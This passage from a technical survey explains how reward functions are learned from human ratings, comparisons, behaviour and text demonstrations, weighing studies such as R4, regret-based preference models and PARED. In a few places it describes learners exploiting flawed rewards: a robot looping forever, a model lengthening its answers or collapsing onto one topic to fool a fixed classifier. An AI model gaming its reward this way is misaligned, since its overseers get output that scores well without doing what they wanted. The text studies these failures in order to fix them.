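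The proof assumes that the ratings contain no mistakes, that the classes cover non-overlapping ranges of returns, and that the reward model can represent the true reward. It also assumes exact ranks, but a second version allows soft ranks to be off by up to 0.45 with three classes and 0.31 with ten.

The theorem identifies the rewards that fit the ratings, but there may be many. If the colleague rates the direct route 0, the swerve 1 and the detour 2, every w above 4 fits perfectly under R4, and only more ratings can narrow the range. Counting the pairs in the wrong order would also be complete and minimal. R4's advantage is that a neural network can learn from it by small adjustments.

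Because people make mistakes, the developers also analysed noisy ratings. With these, R4 fits the average rating a clip would receive, and it still ranks clips correctly if better clips get higher ratings on average. In a simulated balancing task, the developers moved a share of the ratings up or down by one class at random. R4 with 80% of the ratings moved did about as well as White's method with 10% moved. Neither the analysis nor the test shows that R4 can handle a bias that reverses the averages, so if the colleague consistently overrates fast trips, R4 will learn to rush.

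### Simulated raters with up to 17 classes

R4's developers compared it with White's method and three comparison-based methods on six simulated tasks, such as walking and standing up. R4 learned significantly faster than all the others on three tasks and reached a higher final return on four. In the running task, for example, it reached an average return of 748, while the comparison-based methods reached 464 to 502. It was no better than White's method on the two tasks with a four-legged robot.

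The test favoured ratings, though. The simulated rater made no mistakes and used between 10 and 17 classes, but few people could use 17 consistently. Each rating could contain up to 4.1 bits of information, while a comparison contains at most 1, and every method had the same number of answers.

A more accurate reward didn't always produce a better robot. In the running task, the developers measured how closely each learned reward's ranking of behaviours matched the true reward's ranking, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. R4 scored 0.60 and the comparison-based methods scored between 0.81 and 0.88, yet R4's robot ran best. The methods were each scored on behaviours from their own training runs, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

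### Eight people with their own scales

The developers then asked eight people to rate clips of two simulated robots. Seven rated a robot arm reaching for a target, and six rated a one-legged robot hopping forward. Participants watched 159 clips of the arm and 115 of the hopper, and the developers used 100 ratings from each person for each task. Participants could choose how many classes to use, skip a clip, or add a lower class if a clip was worse than any they had seen before.

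The raters used between 4 and 12 classes, averaging more than six, and some put only one clip in a class. This could be a problem for R4, which draws one clip from every class. A clip that is alone in its class is included in every draw, so a mistake about it counts far more than a mistake about one clip in a class of 50.

R4 clearly beat White's method on both tasks. The hopper reached an average return of 1,410 with R4 and 724 with White's method. The researchers trained separate reward models for each participant, so they didn't have to decide whether one person's 5 means the same as another's, as a developer who pools ratings from many people would.

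The participants who filled in a workload questionnaire gave an average score of 2.05 on a scale from 1 (low) to 7 (high). This shows that rating is easy, but not that it is easier than comparing, because nobody in the study gave comparisons. The instructions also made rating easier by ranking example behaviours. For the hopper, the order from worst to best was falling immediately, standing briefly, hopping once and hopping repeatedly. People who have to invent their own scale may find the task harder and be less consistent.

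### When the rater's standards change

Someone who watches a robot improve will probably rate it more strictly. R4 can accommodate some of this change because its loss needs only the order of the classes. White's method can't easily do so because its results get worse when the number of classes is outside the best range.

In the simulations, the rater began with narrow classes for poor behaviour, so that the learner could tell a terrible attempt from a bad one. After the first 40 ratings, the program merged these into broader classes. For the coffee robot, a colleague might start by distinguishing "dropped the cup" from "spilled half of it", and later call both "bad". Merging is safe because it removes distinctions without reversing any. The rater can also add a new top class when the robot does better than in any earlier attempt.

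Keeping the same labels but changing their meaning is riskier. Suppose the colleague calls a mediocre trip "good" on Monday because it is the best so far, then calls a better one "neutral" on Friday. R4 will learn that Monday's trip was better. To prevent this, the colleague would have to rate some old trips again, or the learner would have to compare ratings only within a session. The simulated rater changed its classes on schedule but never their meaning, and the human participants rated a fixed set of clips rather than an improving robot. R4's flexibility therefore remains untested with people whose standards shift during training.

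### A vision-language model as the rater

In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) got ratings from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model that also accepts images. They used 10,000 ratings for each of three simulated robot-arm tasks. At 14 ratings a minute, a person would take about 12 hours to give that many. A person writes one sentence describing the task. Gemini then analyses an image or a short sequence of images and chooses a rating, such as bad, average or good, based on this analysis.

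White's method was unstable with these ratings, so Luu and colleagues made two changes. They included every class in each training batch and gave rare classes more weight, because bad clips vastly outnumbered the rest at first. They also replaced the cross-entropy loss with the mean absolute error, which, unlike cross-entropy, limits the loss from any one confident disagreement with a wrong label. Changing the loss helped most. In one task, they also tried assuming that a tenth of the labels were random, as Christiano and colleagues did with human comparisons, but this didn't work.

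The improved method beat the alternatives in six of seven groups of tasks. Its lead was largest in a simulated kitchen with 20 tasks. With 75 answers per task, a method that asked Gemini for comparisons learned almost nothing there. On a real robot arm, with 50 human demonstrations per task, the improved method opened a drawer in 60% of attempts, compared with 23% for copying the demonstrations.

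Gemini sometimes gave the same clip different ratings, even with its randomness setting at zero. Luu and colleagues had it rate expert demonstrations ten times and checked the "bad" and "good" ratings against whether the task was complete. Its ratings were correct 90% of the time for sweeping an object into a hole, but only 65% for opening a drawer and 67% for getting a ball into a goal.

These figures varied little between repetitions. This consistency seems more worrying than reassuring, because errors that recur each time are a bias, and asking again won't average them out. Luu and colleagues find it reassuring, but they attribute one kind of error to a bias in the model. When they offered only "good" and "bad" as ratings for the drawer, Gemini sometimes called an open drawer bad. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but they could still make them on the same clips every time.

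Using a model avoids some of the problems with human raters. It doesn't get tired, and its standards don't rise as the robot improves, because it rates each clip without reference to earlier ones. The other assumptions remain but are harder to see. Someone still chose the number of classes. Two worked best for sweeping and three for the drawer, while four was worse for both. For the kitchen tasks, someone also decided that "average" should include moments when the target object comes into view. The most important assumption is that one sentence expresses everything the person wants. If the coffee robot's sentence is "bring the coffee to the desk", Gemini may rate a trip that brushes past a colleague as good, and no person is checking the ratings.

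### Scores for written answers

Developers of language models also want to know whether an answer is good, not just whether it is better than another. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that gives every answer a probability for each score from 1 to 9. It is an ordinary language model that takes the answer and a set of criteria as input, and each score's probability comes from the probability the model assigns to that digit as the next token.

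The model is trained on comparisons between answers. Its predicted chance that answer A beats answer B is the chance that a score drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's. Suppose A has a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 5, while B is equally likely to get a 6 or a 4. A always wins with a 7 and wins half the time with a 5, so its chance of winning is 80%. If the rater chose A, training raises this figure. The Bradley–Terry model is a special case in which the score difference follows a logistic distribution.

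The researchers trained models of four sizes on about 130,000 comparisons. The best averaged 74.2% on four standard tests of reward models, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o, the strongest earlier model in their table. Training the same model with the Bradley–Terry loss instead lowered its results by 1.1 to 2.1 points.

Comparisons can't determine what a score of 7 means. Training pushes the chosen answer towards 9 and the rejected one towards 1, even if both are poor. The scores stay tied to quality through the prompt, which describes 1–3 as bad, 4–6 as normal and 7–9 as good, and through whatever the language model already associates with those words.

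The researchers therefore added a quality label to each answer and trained the model to keep its scores within the matching third of the scale. The labels made the scores easier to interpret. When the model scored 100 excellent and 100 poor answers that experts had picked, it mostly gave the excellent ones 7–9 and the poor ones 1–3. The gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy also fell from 10.6% to 5.2%. The average result on the four tests hardly changed.

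For general topics, most of these labels came from GPT-4o. It scored every answer for qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness, and the researchers converted the average into good, normal or bad. People corrected the labels only where they could check an answer, as in mathematics and programming. The absolute scale therefore largely reflects GPT-4o's judgment. GPT-4o also helped to verify the labels in the confidence test, so part of the improvement may reflect agreement with GPT-4o. The researchers suspect that these coarse labels made results worse on some tests. For role-play conversations, six human experts supplied the labels, which improved results on every measure.

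The researchers also discarded every pair in which the chosen answer had a lower quality label than the rejected one. They call these pairs annotation errors and report that such pairs made up less than 0.1% of the data. But ratings and rankings can conflict for other reasons, such as a rater caring about something the quality score leaves out, and discarding the pairs hides those conflicts.

A distribution of scores can represent disagreement between raters, which a single number can't. If half the raters would give an answer a 9 and the other half a 2, the model can put 50% on each. But the researchers use the average of the distribution as the reward, which is 5.5 in this case. An answer that everyone finds middling, with 50% on 5 and 50% on 6, gets the same reward. The researchers suggest subtracting a penalty for uncertainty, which would favour the middling answer.

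## Studies of how people choose and act

Most methods so far, including the one by Christiano and colleagues, assume that people judge behaviour by the reward it collected. But someone watching a clip also sees where the behaviour starts and where it is heading, and may care more about whether the decisions were good.

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) call the usual assumption the partial return model. They propose an alternative model in which people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far each decision fell short of the best one available.

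### Two ways to score a clip

Let V(s) be the highest return that anyone could still expect to collect from state s onward. If nothing in the task depends on chance, the two scores are

partial return = sum of the rewards in the clip,

regret = V(first state) − [partial return + V(last state)].

Regret compares what was achievable when the clip began with what the clip collected plus what is still achievable when it ends. If every decision was the best available, regret is zero. Both models then use the Bradley–Terry formula, here with β = 1:

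Partial return: P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[return of A − return of B])).

Regret: P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[regret of B − regret of A])).

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In clip A, the car heads for the wall, and the clip ends just before it crashes. In clip B, the car starts in similar danger but escapes with a scrape. Suppose a crash has a reward of −10, a scrape has a reward of −2, and everything else has a reward of 0.

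| | Clip A: heading for the wall | Clip B: escaping with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Best achievable at the start | 0 | −2 |
| Collected in the clip | 0 | −2 |
| Best achievable at the end | −10 | 0 |
| Regret | 10 | 0 |

Under the partial return model, people choose clip A 88% of the time because the crash isn't in that clip, whereas under the regret model they almost always choose clip B.

When outcomes depend partly on chance, regret is the sum over all steps of V(s) − Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a and acting as well as possible afterwards. This keeps lucky outcomes from making a decision look better. A clip in which someone buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return, but it still has positive regret because buying the ticket was a bad decision.

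The two models agree when both clips start in the same place and run to the end of the task, and nothing depends on chance. The coffee robot's routes meet these conditions, so the earlier examples hold whichever model is right. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) has its simulated raters compare whole attempts for this reason.

Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited answers based on regret always determine which policies are best, while answers based on partial return may not. Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its goal. If we add 2 to the reward for each step, clips of the same length all gain the same amount, so comparing them by partial return gives the same answers as before. But the van now earns 1 point per step and does best by never arriving. The proof shows that answers based on regret would be more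 useful to a learner, but it does not show that people give them.

### Fifty people and a delivery van

Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants learned to drive a van around a grid, where they earned 50 points for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. They also lost 1 or 2 points per move, depending on the road surface, gained a point for each coin and lost one for each roadblock. The instructions gave these amounts in dollars. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short paths. The researchers excluded people who scored poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

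The regret model predicted participants' answers better than the partial return model did. Its average cross-entropy loss on held-out answers was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. The regret model therefore gave the actual answers a geometric mean probability of about 57%, and the partial return model about 54%. When the difference in partial return was held fixed at one or two points, people's choices still correlated with the values of the start and end states.

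The researchers then split the answers into training sets of different sizes and learned a reward from each. With about 180 or more answers, both models always led to near-optimal driving. With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model did so more often, so the choice of model matters most when feedback is scarce. These results may understate the regret model's advantage, because the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help the partial return model. Without that batch, the partial return model produced a van that drove worse than one moving at random.

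However, neither model predicts individual answers well, and all the evidence comes from one map. The participants had practised driving the van, so they knew what each move would lead to. *SP3O* (2026) objects that the regret model assumes such knowledge, and proposes a model between the two that requires less of it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) takes another model from Marklund and Van Roy, which adds the reward that people anticipate after the clip but leaves out the value of the starting state. This model also scores the car that escapes higher (−2 against −10). Unlike the regret model, it scores a clip that starts near the goal higher than an equally well-driven one that starts far away.

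### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of why methods built on partial return work as well as they do, even if people judge by regret. The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), which is zero for the best action in a state and negative for any other. A clip's regret is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed. A method that applies the usual partial-return formula to regret-based answers therefore fits an advantage to each step and treats it as a reward.

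With perfect estimates, this mistake leaves the best policies unchanged. Every state has an action worth 0 and none worth more, so the robot maximizes its total by always taking the best action. The change is a form of potential shaping, with Φ equal to V. It also speeds up learning, because the robot finds out immediately whether an action was good instead of waiting for the consequences.

Small errors in the estimates can cause bad behavior. Adding a constant to the estimate for every step doesn't affect how well the estimates fit comparisons between clips of equal length, so the best actions might be estimated at +0.1 instead of 0. A coffee robot could then collect points forever by circling the corridor and never deliver the coffee. If the best actions are estimated at −0.1, the robot will finish as soon as it can, which is harmful in a task that should continue.

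Knox and colleagues tested this with simulated answers in 90 small grid worlds. Over 1,080 runs, they compared a robot that treated the learned numbers as rewards with one that took the action with the highest number in each state. Performance differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, whether going round in a loop earned or lost points predicted which robot did better. Including clips that continue after the task has ended, with zero reward for each extra step, brought the learned numbers for the best actions closer to 0. This reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

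Mistaking advantages for rewards could also matter when the environment changes. Sharp turns have a negative advantage while the coffee cup is open, so a robot that makes this mistake will keep avoiding them even after the cup gets a lid.

The distinction between the two ways of judging usually matters less for language models, because developers mostly treat a whole answer as a single action and ignore later turns of the conversation. Ignoring later turns is arbitrary if the numbers are partial returns but justified if they are advantages, because an advantage already includes an action's later consequences. The van experiment is therefore more relevant to judging unfinished work than finished answers. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge a partial chain of reasoning by where they expect it to lead and how it compares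 with the best alternative.

### Changing the raters instead of the formula

A developer who prefers the simpler formula could try to get people to follow it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tests three ways to do this in a similar delivery game. The researchers showed people each clip's partial return or regret, taught people to calculate it, or changed only the wording of the question. They also tested whether the teaching carried over to a new game with different rewards. The table shows whether people's answers moved toward the intended model, compared with a control group.

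| Intervention | People per group | Toward partial return | Toward regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the score of each clip | 39–43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach it in one game, test in another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Change the question | 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Too little to be sure |

Showing the scores works only in an experiment, because a developer who could calculate them would already know the reward. The other two methods are usable in practice, but calculating regret seems tiring. People who had learned to do it reported more trouble concentrating in the new game than those who had learned partial return. Their answers also had less room to shift toward regret, because the control group's answers already matched regret more closely than the partial return group's answers matched partial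 return.

Rewording the question took the least effort of the methods and had the least predictable effects. Compared with the neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?", asking about "better immediate outcomes" moved people slightly toward partial return. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, the researchers asked ten people which path they would "prefer to start with". They wanted answers that accounted for both luck and the van's final position, but the answers moved significantly toward regret, which ignores luck.

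The learned rewards usually improved as well, although the researchers judged this from performance curves without a statistical test. One exception was the group trained to calculate partial return and tested in the same game. Their answers fitted the partial return formula better, but the reward learned from them led to worse driving than the reward learned from the control group's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say this happened because the formula does not determine which policies are best. Getting people's answers to fit a formula better is therefore not enough if the formula discards information that the learner needs.

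Another objection is that training people to fit a formula may change what they want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change only how people turn their reward into answers. This is plausible in their experiments, where everyone had been taught the same reward, but we can't tell from them what would happen to people with their own preferences. Those preferences may be easy to change. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite decades of behavioural research in which people constructed preferences on the spot from cues in the situation. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), raters failed to notice when experimenters had swapped their stated preferences. If someone has no settled view about which of two answers is kinder, the wording of the question may help to create one.

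How serious this is depends on whose preferences the developer wants to learn. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes projects in which raters are meant to apply the designers' standards. The developers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human comparisons, wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They wrote the raters' instructions, and when choosing raters they counted less than 75% agreement with the researchers against a candidate. Training raters to answer in a certain way fits that purpose, but it is much harder to defend if the developer presents the result as what the public wants.

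### Mistakes that repeat

When people act instead of comparing, the usual model treats their mistakes as independent. Under noisily rational choice, a colleague who took the wrong corridor yesterday is no more likely to take it today. But people have habits, and Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, model these by applying the exponential formula to whole policies:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β · expected return of the policy).

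A person settles on a policy, usually a good one, and keeps using it. Each action the learner observes therefore helps it identify the policy and so predict what the person will do next.

This changes how much repeated behaviour can reveal about a reward. Suppose a colleague steers the coffee robot along the direct route four days in a row. With β = 1 and independent mistakes, each trip multiplies the odds of the hasty reward over the cautious one by 7.4, which gives about 3,000 to 1 after four trips. But if the colleague chose a route once, with the same probability of a mistake, and has followed it ever since, the four trips count as one choice and the odds stay at 7.4 to 1.

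Laidlaw and Dragan tested how well their model predicted players' next actions in recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. A model of noisily rational choice did no better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens tested. Laidlaw and Dragan's model did nearly as well as a network trained on other people's games, although it used only the current player's earlier moves in a game lasting less than three minutes.

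In Laidlaw and Dragan's examples, a player returned to the same situation several times and made the same poor move each time. Skalse and Abate's guarantee for noisy rationality doesn't cover such a player, and averaging over more games would not help, because the mistake would recur.

The experiment measured how well the models predict actions when the reward is known, and Laidlaw and Dragan left reward inference to future work. They argue that a model can't be expected to infer the right reward if it can't explain behaviour under that reward. The game is very different from judging text, since players must move quickly and coordinate with a partner. But a rater could also have a fixed habit, such as favouring longer answers, and a learner would then be wrong to treat each judgement as independent evidence.

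### What people notice

People may repeat some mistakes because of what they overlook. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues used explanations to direct people's attention to a neglected feature. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) try to infer from behaviour what a person neglected. In their model, a driver plans using only some of the objects on the road. Considering each additional object takes effort, so the driver tends to include those that matter most for the plan. Habit also affects what the driver considers, so someone who learned to drive in southern California may ignore ice.

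In one simulated scene, a driver who tended to ignore ice drove over two icy patches about equally often. The researchers gave an ordinary inverse reinforcement learning method the correct rewards for everything except ice and let it fit the discount factor, the amount of randomness and a bonus for driving on ice. But no bonus in the model could reproduce the effect of not noticing the ice. The fitted driver was more erratic, sometimes missed the goal and mostly drove over only one of the patches.

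With the right model of attention, the researchers could recover many of the simulated drivers' biases, but they had more difficulty recovering a tendency to ignore parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that the drivers usually attended to them anyway, so the bias had little effect on their behaviour.

All these drivers were simulated, even in the scenes taken from real traffic recordings. The evidence from people comes from an earlier study of the underlying theory, *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021), in which 825 participants planned routes through mazes. The researchers measured which obstacles participants reported noticing, which they remembered and which they uncovered with the mouse. Across nine such measures, the theory predicted attention more consistently than its rivals. This supports the account of attention, but nobody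 inferred a reward from these people's choices. A rater reading a long answer also has to decide what to check, but a text lacks the few separate obstacles of a maze, whose importance is easy to calculate.

### How far ahead people look

In earlier simulations, each short-sighted person had a fixed planning limit. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lets the limit vary with the situation. Its method learns one reward and several policies, each of which adds up that reward over a different number of steps. Another network sets how much weight each policy gets in each situation.

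The data came from 52 people crossing a simulated road on foot and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The table shows how often each method's most likely action matched what the participant did in episodes held back from training.

| Method | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed planning depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
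| Depth that varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Most of the improvement in the crossing task came from limiting the planning depth, while most of the improvement on the highway came from letting that depth vary. Direct imitation still predicted actions best, but it doesn't produce a reward function.

The better model of planning changed the inferred reward surprisingly little. Rewards from the new and standard methods had an average correlation of 0.75 in the crossing task and 0.86 on the highway. Two runs of the same method agreed only slightly better in the crossing task and about equally well on the highway. The extra complexity may not be worth four times the computation for someone who wants the reward rather than accurate predictions.

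It is also uncertain whether the inferred depth measures real foresight. More anxious participants showed less variation in depth (a correlation of −0.30), but the correlation was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for task scores. More impulsive participants changed their depth more when a vehicle was near, but this was significant only on the highway, where estimates of that change varied considerably between training runs. Both tasks involve quick decisions in traffic, whereas a person comparing two texts can usually stop and reread, so these planning depths can't be assumed to apply to raters.

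### Mistakes that may not be mistakes

Sometimes the person acted sensibly on information the learner doesn't have. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who prescribe treatment A for low blood pressure and treatment B for high blood pressure. If a quarter of patients have low blood pressure but the records don't include blood pressure, a standard learner will conclude that B is better and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time. The raters who knew whether the coffee cup had a lid caused a similar problem for comparisons.

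Benac and colleagues assume that the experts acted almost optimally and ask how much hidden information this would require. Their method learns a single reward for all patients from the recorded data. It then keeps that reward fixed and adds the smallest adjustments for each patient that make the observed actions look nearly optimal. The total size of the adjustments is their estimate of how much information is missing.

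One study used hospital records of intensive care patients with low blood pressure. Every hour, clinicians could give fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, both or neither. Using 14 clinical measurements and the time, the standard method matched 63% of their actions. With the adjustments, this rose to 89%.

The method can make real errors look like good decisions, because it chooses each patient's adjustments after seeing what the clinicians did. It still matched 90% of the actions when the researchers gave it only the time, so a close match doesn't show that most of the apparent errors were good decisions. The size of the adjustments is more informative, since it rose from 5.6 with all the measurements to 13.7 with only the time. In simulated navigation tasks where the researchers knew what was missing, the size also grew with the number of hidden facts that affected decisions.

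Intensive care records leave out more of what the decision-maker knew than records of text ratings do, because clinicians can examine the patient. A rater and a reward model are usually given the same prompt and answers, but the rater may also know the subject or have looked something up. A learner that has only the text can then treat a choice based on that knowledge as a mistake.

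## Learning a language model's reward from few demonstrations

A person can write the answer they want from a language model instead of judging the model's answers. Even a short text involves hundreds of word choices, so a few demonstrations may reveal a lot about what the writer values.

Sun and van der Schaar describe a decision problem in which adding a token to a text has only one possible result. A learner can therefore generate any number of answers and compare them with the demonstrations, whereas a robot would have to make real trips to do the same.

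Developers usually train a model to imitate demonstrations through supervised fine-tuning. The model sees the prompt and the first part of a demonstrated answer, and training makes the next demonstrated token more probable. This gives the model no practice in continuing its own text, including its own mistakes, and no way to score an answer that nobody demonstrated. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward from the demonstrations. The model then writes its own answers and learns from the scores they get under that reward.

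Training on an inferred reward can work much better than fine-tuning when the demonstrations show only final answers. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) trained models to multiply four-digit numbers from examples that gave the product without the working. Fine-tuning reached 0.5% accuracy, while training on a reward inferred from the same examples reached 94.9%. Training with a verifier, a program that checks each answer, reached 93.8%. But fine-tuning did better than the inferred reward, by 94.5% to 81.6%, when the task was to derive a molecule's formula from a text code for its structure.

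### Training against a classifier

Most methods for inferring a reward from text follow an adversarial recipe, which Ho and Ermon introduced for control tasks in 2016.

1. Have the model answer the same prompts as the demonstrator.
2. Train a classifier to estimate D, the probability that an answer is a demonstration and not the model's own.
3. Train the model to write answers with a high D, usually with a penalty for straying from the original model.
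4. Retrain the classifier on the model's new answers and return to step 3.

Given equal numbers of both kinds of answer, the best possible classifier calculates

D(answer) = p(answer | demonstrator) / [p(answer | demonstrator) + p(answer | model)].

Suppose 60% of the demonstrations end with a question, but only 20% of the model's answers do. The classifier gives an answer with a final question a D of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, and one without a D of 0.33. If the classifier never changes, the model will learn to end every answer with a question. Retraining the classifier at that point lowers D to 0.38 for answers with a final question and raises it to 1 for those without, which rewards the model for leaving the question out. The reward stops favoring either kind of answer only when the model also ends 60% of its answers with a question, because D is then 0.5 for every answer.

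Bou and colleagues rewarded a model for writing abstracts that a fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, mistook for real biomedical ones. The reward kept rising, but 125 of the last 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. When they used a judge that they kept retraining, nearly all the abstracts were biomedical and their topics stayed varied.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) derives the recipe by assuming that the demonstrator makes a noisily rational choice among all possible answers, weighted towards those the original model already tends to write. The probability that the demonstrator writes an answer is proportional to the original model's probability of writing it, multiplied by an exponential of the answer's reward. Any regular difference between the demonstrator and the model therefore counts as a preference. For example, if people make more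 typing errors than the model does, the classifier will reward typing errors.

Earlier work on text tried to avoid rewarding such marks of authorship. In 2024, Sun and van der Schaar trained a classifier to distinguish a fine-tuned model's answers from the original model's, so that both sets came from models. They then kept the classifier fixed and used it to pick the best of several answers. Also in 2024, Wulfmeier and colleagues studied how to scale up inverse reinforcement learning as an alternative to fine-tuning.

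### PARED's eight features

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, use a classifier small enough for a person to inspect. Their method, PARED, reduces each answer to eight numbers:

- a helpfulness score from 1 to 10, divided by 10, from the language model Gemma 3 27B
- a harmlessness score from the same model, on the same scale
- five topic proportions, which a standard statistical method estimates from the words in the answer
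- the length in tokens, divided by 2,048.

The classifier is a logistic regression,

D = 1 / (1 + exp(−[b + w · P])),

where P contains the eight numbers, their squares and the product of every pair, 44 terms in all. Fitting sets the constant b and the list of weights w. The reward for an answer is

r = log D,

which is −0.69 when D is 0.5 and approaches 0 as D approaches 1. Once the averages of the 44 terms are the same for the demonstrations and the model's answers, this classifier can do no better than guess. PARED therefore resembles Abbeel and Ng's method of matching an expert's feature totals.

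For the main experiment, GPT-5.1 answered each prompt twice, once for adults and once for children. Wiliński and colleagues used these answers to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with a separate classifier for each audience. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on 400 new prompts per audience. It judged each pair in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if Gemini's choice changed. The table shows win rates, excluding ties, with 95% confidence intervals.

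| Training | 500 demonstrations | 4,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 57.9% (54.0–61.7) | 79.0% (75.7–81.9) |
| PARED alone | 64.6% (60.6–68.3) | 72.1% (68.4–75.5) |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 65.5% (61.6–69.1) | 85.8% (83.0–88.2) |
| Gemma's scores as the reward | not reported | 72.4% (68.5–75.9) |
| Fine-tuning, then Gemma's scores as the reward | not reported | 73.8% (70.4–77.0) |

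With 500 demonstrations, both versions of PARED beat fine-tuning by about 7 points, but the intervals overlap slightly and don't account for variation between training runs. PARED's lead after fine-tuning also disappeared in a version without the length feature, where both methods scored 58.0%, although that version also trained for a different amount of time.

A more serious doubt is that the whole gain with 500 demonstrations could have come from Gemma's scores. The reward in the fourth row is the average of Gemma's helpfulness and harmlessness scores, so it uses the prompts but none of the demonstrated answers. It did as well as PARED alone with 4,000 demonstrations and better than PARED with 500, though the comparison with 500 isn't fair because the fourth-row model was trained on more prompts.

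The results after fine-tuning on 4,000 demonstrations are better evidence that PARED learns something from the demonstrations. Maximising Gemma's scores made the fine-tuned model worse, while PARED, which learned from the demonstrations how to weigh those scores, improved it. However, when the researchers trained Gemma 3 4B instead of Qwen, maximising the scores after fine-tuning did better than PARED, with a win rate of 75.9% against 61.8%.

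It is also unclear why PARED improved the fine-tuned Qwen model. The judge came to prefer the model's answers even though a measure of the overall distance between the model's features and those of the demonstrations rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236 during this training.

### Long answers and weak reranking

Wiliński and colleagues also tested PARED without retraining its classifier. The fine-tuned model's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens during this training, while the demonstrations averaged 532. The classifier's weights on length were positive for both audiences, so the model could raise its reward by writing more. By the end, a randomly chosen demonstration outscored a randomly chosen model answer only about 8% of the time. The model's win rate fell from 79.0% before this training to 58.1%.

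With retraining, answers grew only to 648 tokens and the win rate reached 85.8%. Leaving out the length feature worked almost as well, with win rates of 83.7% for a fixed classifier and 84.6% for a retrained one. With 44 terms instead of a neural network, a developer can read the weights and spot this kind of problem early, but only if it involves one of the chosen features.

The learned reward was less useful for choosing among finished answers. Another model, GPT-OSS-20B, wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the researchers compared the highest-reward answer to a random one of the others. The highest-reward answer won 58.2% of the time (54.4–61.9). For adults, the figure was 54.1% (48.8–59.3), which could be due to chance.

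This happened even though the classifier was good at its original task, scoring a GPT-5.1 demonstration higher than a GPT-OSS answer in 83% of random pairs for adults and 91% for children. But the features that distinguish one model from another may not help to rank 16 answers from the same model, especially if the answers are similar. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of answers, one with the demonstration instructions and the other with neutral instructions, the figure fell to 68%.

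### What GPT-5.1 can't show about people

Despite the paper's title, no person wrote the demonstrations or judged the results. GPT-5.1 was instructed to optimise helpfulness and safety. The judge's instructions list both as criteria, and two of PARED's features measure nearly the same qualities. The experiment therefore tests whether PARED can recover a goal that its features already describe well.

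PARED can't learn a preference that none of its eight features captures, such as a person's taste for dry humour. People are also less consistent than GPT-5.1, which followed one fixed instruction for each audience, so they may well have to write more than 500 demonstrations to give the classifier equally clear evidence. The study can't show how many more. If people write short answers because typing is tiring, PARED could learn that they prefer short answers.

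### Demonstrations from people

Most other methods that learn from human writing have used large amounts of it. Cai and colleagues, for example, used about 40,000 published poems. Their classifier, also a language model, compares a human poem with a generated one and either picks the human one or declares a tie. GPT-5 preferred the trained model's poem to the human one 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% for a fine-tuned model. The rewards oscillated during training, a common problem when the model and the classifier adapt to each other.

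Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the classifier less able to rely on who wrote a solution. They count the model's solutions as good examples if the final answer matches the demonstration's. They also insert errors into demonstrations and count these as bad examples, so the good and bad examples each include text from both the model and the demonstrations.

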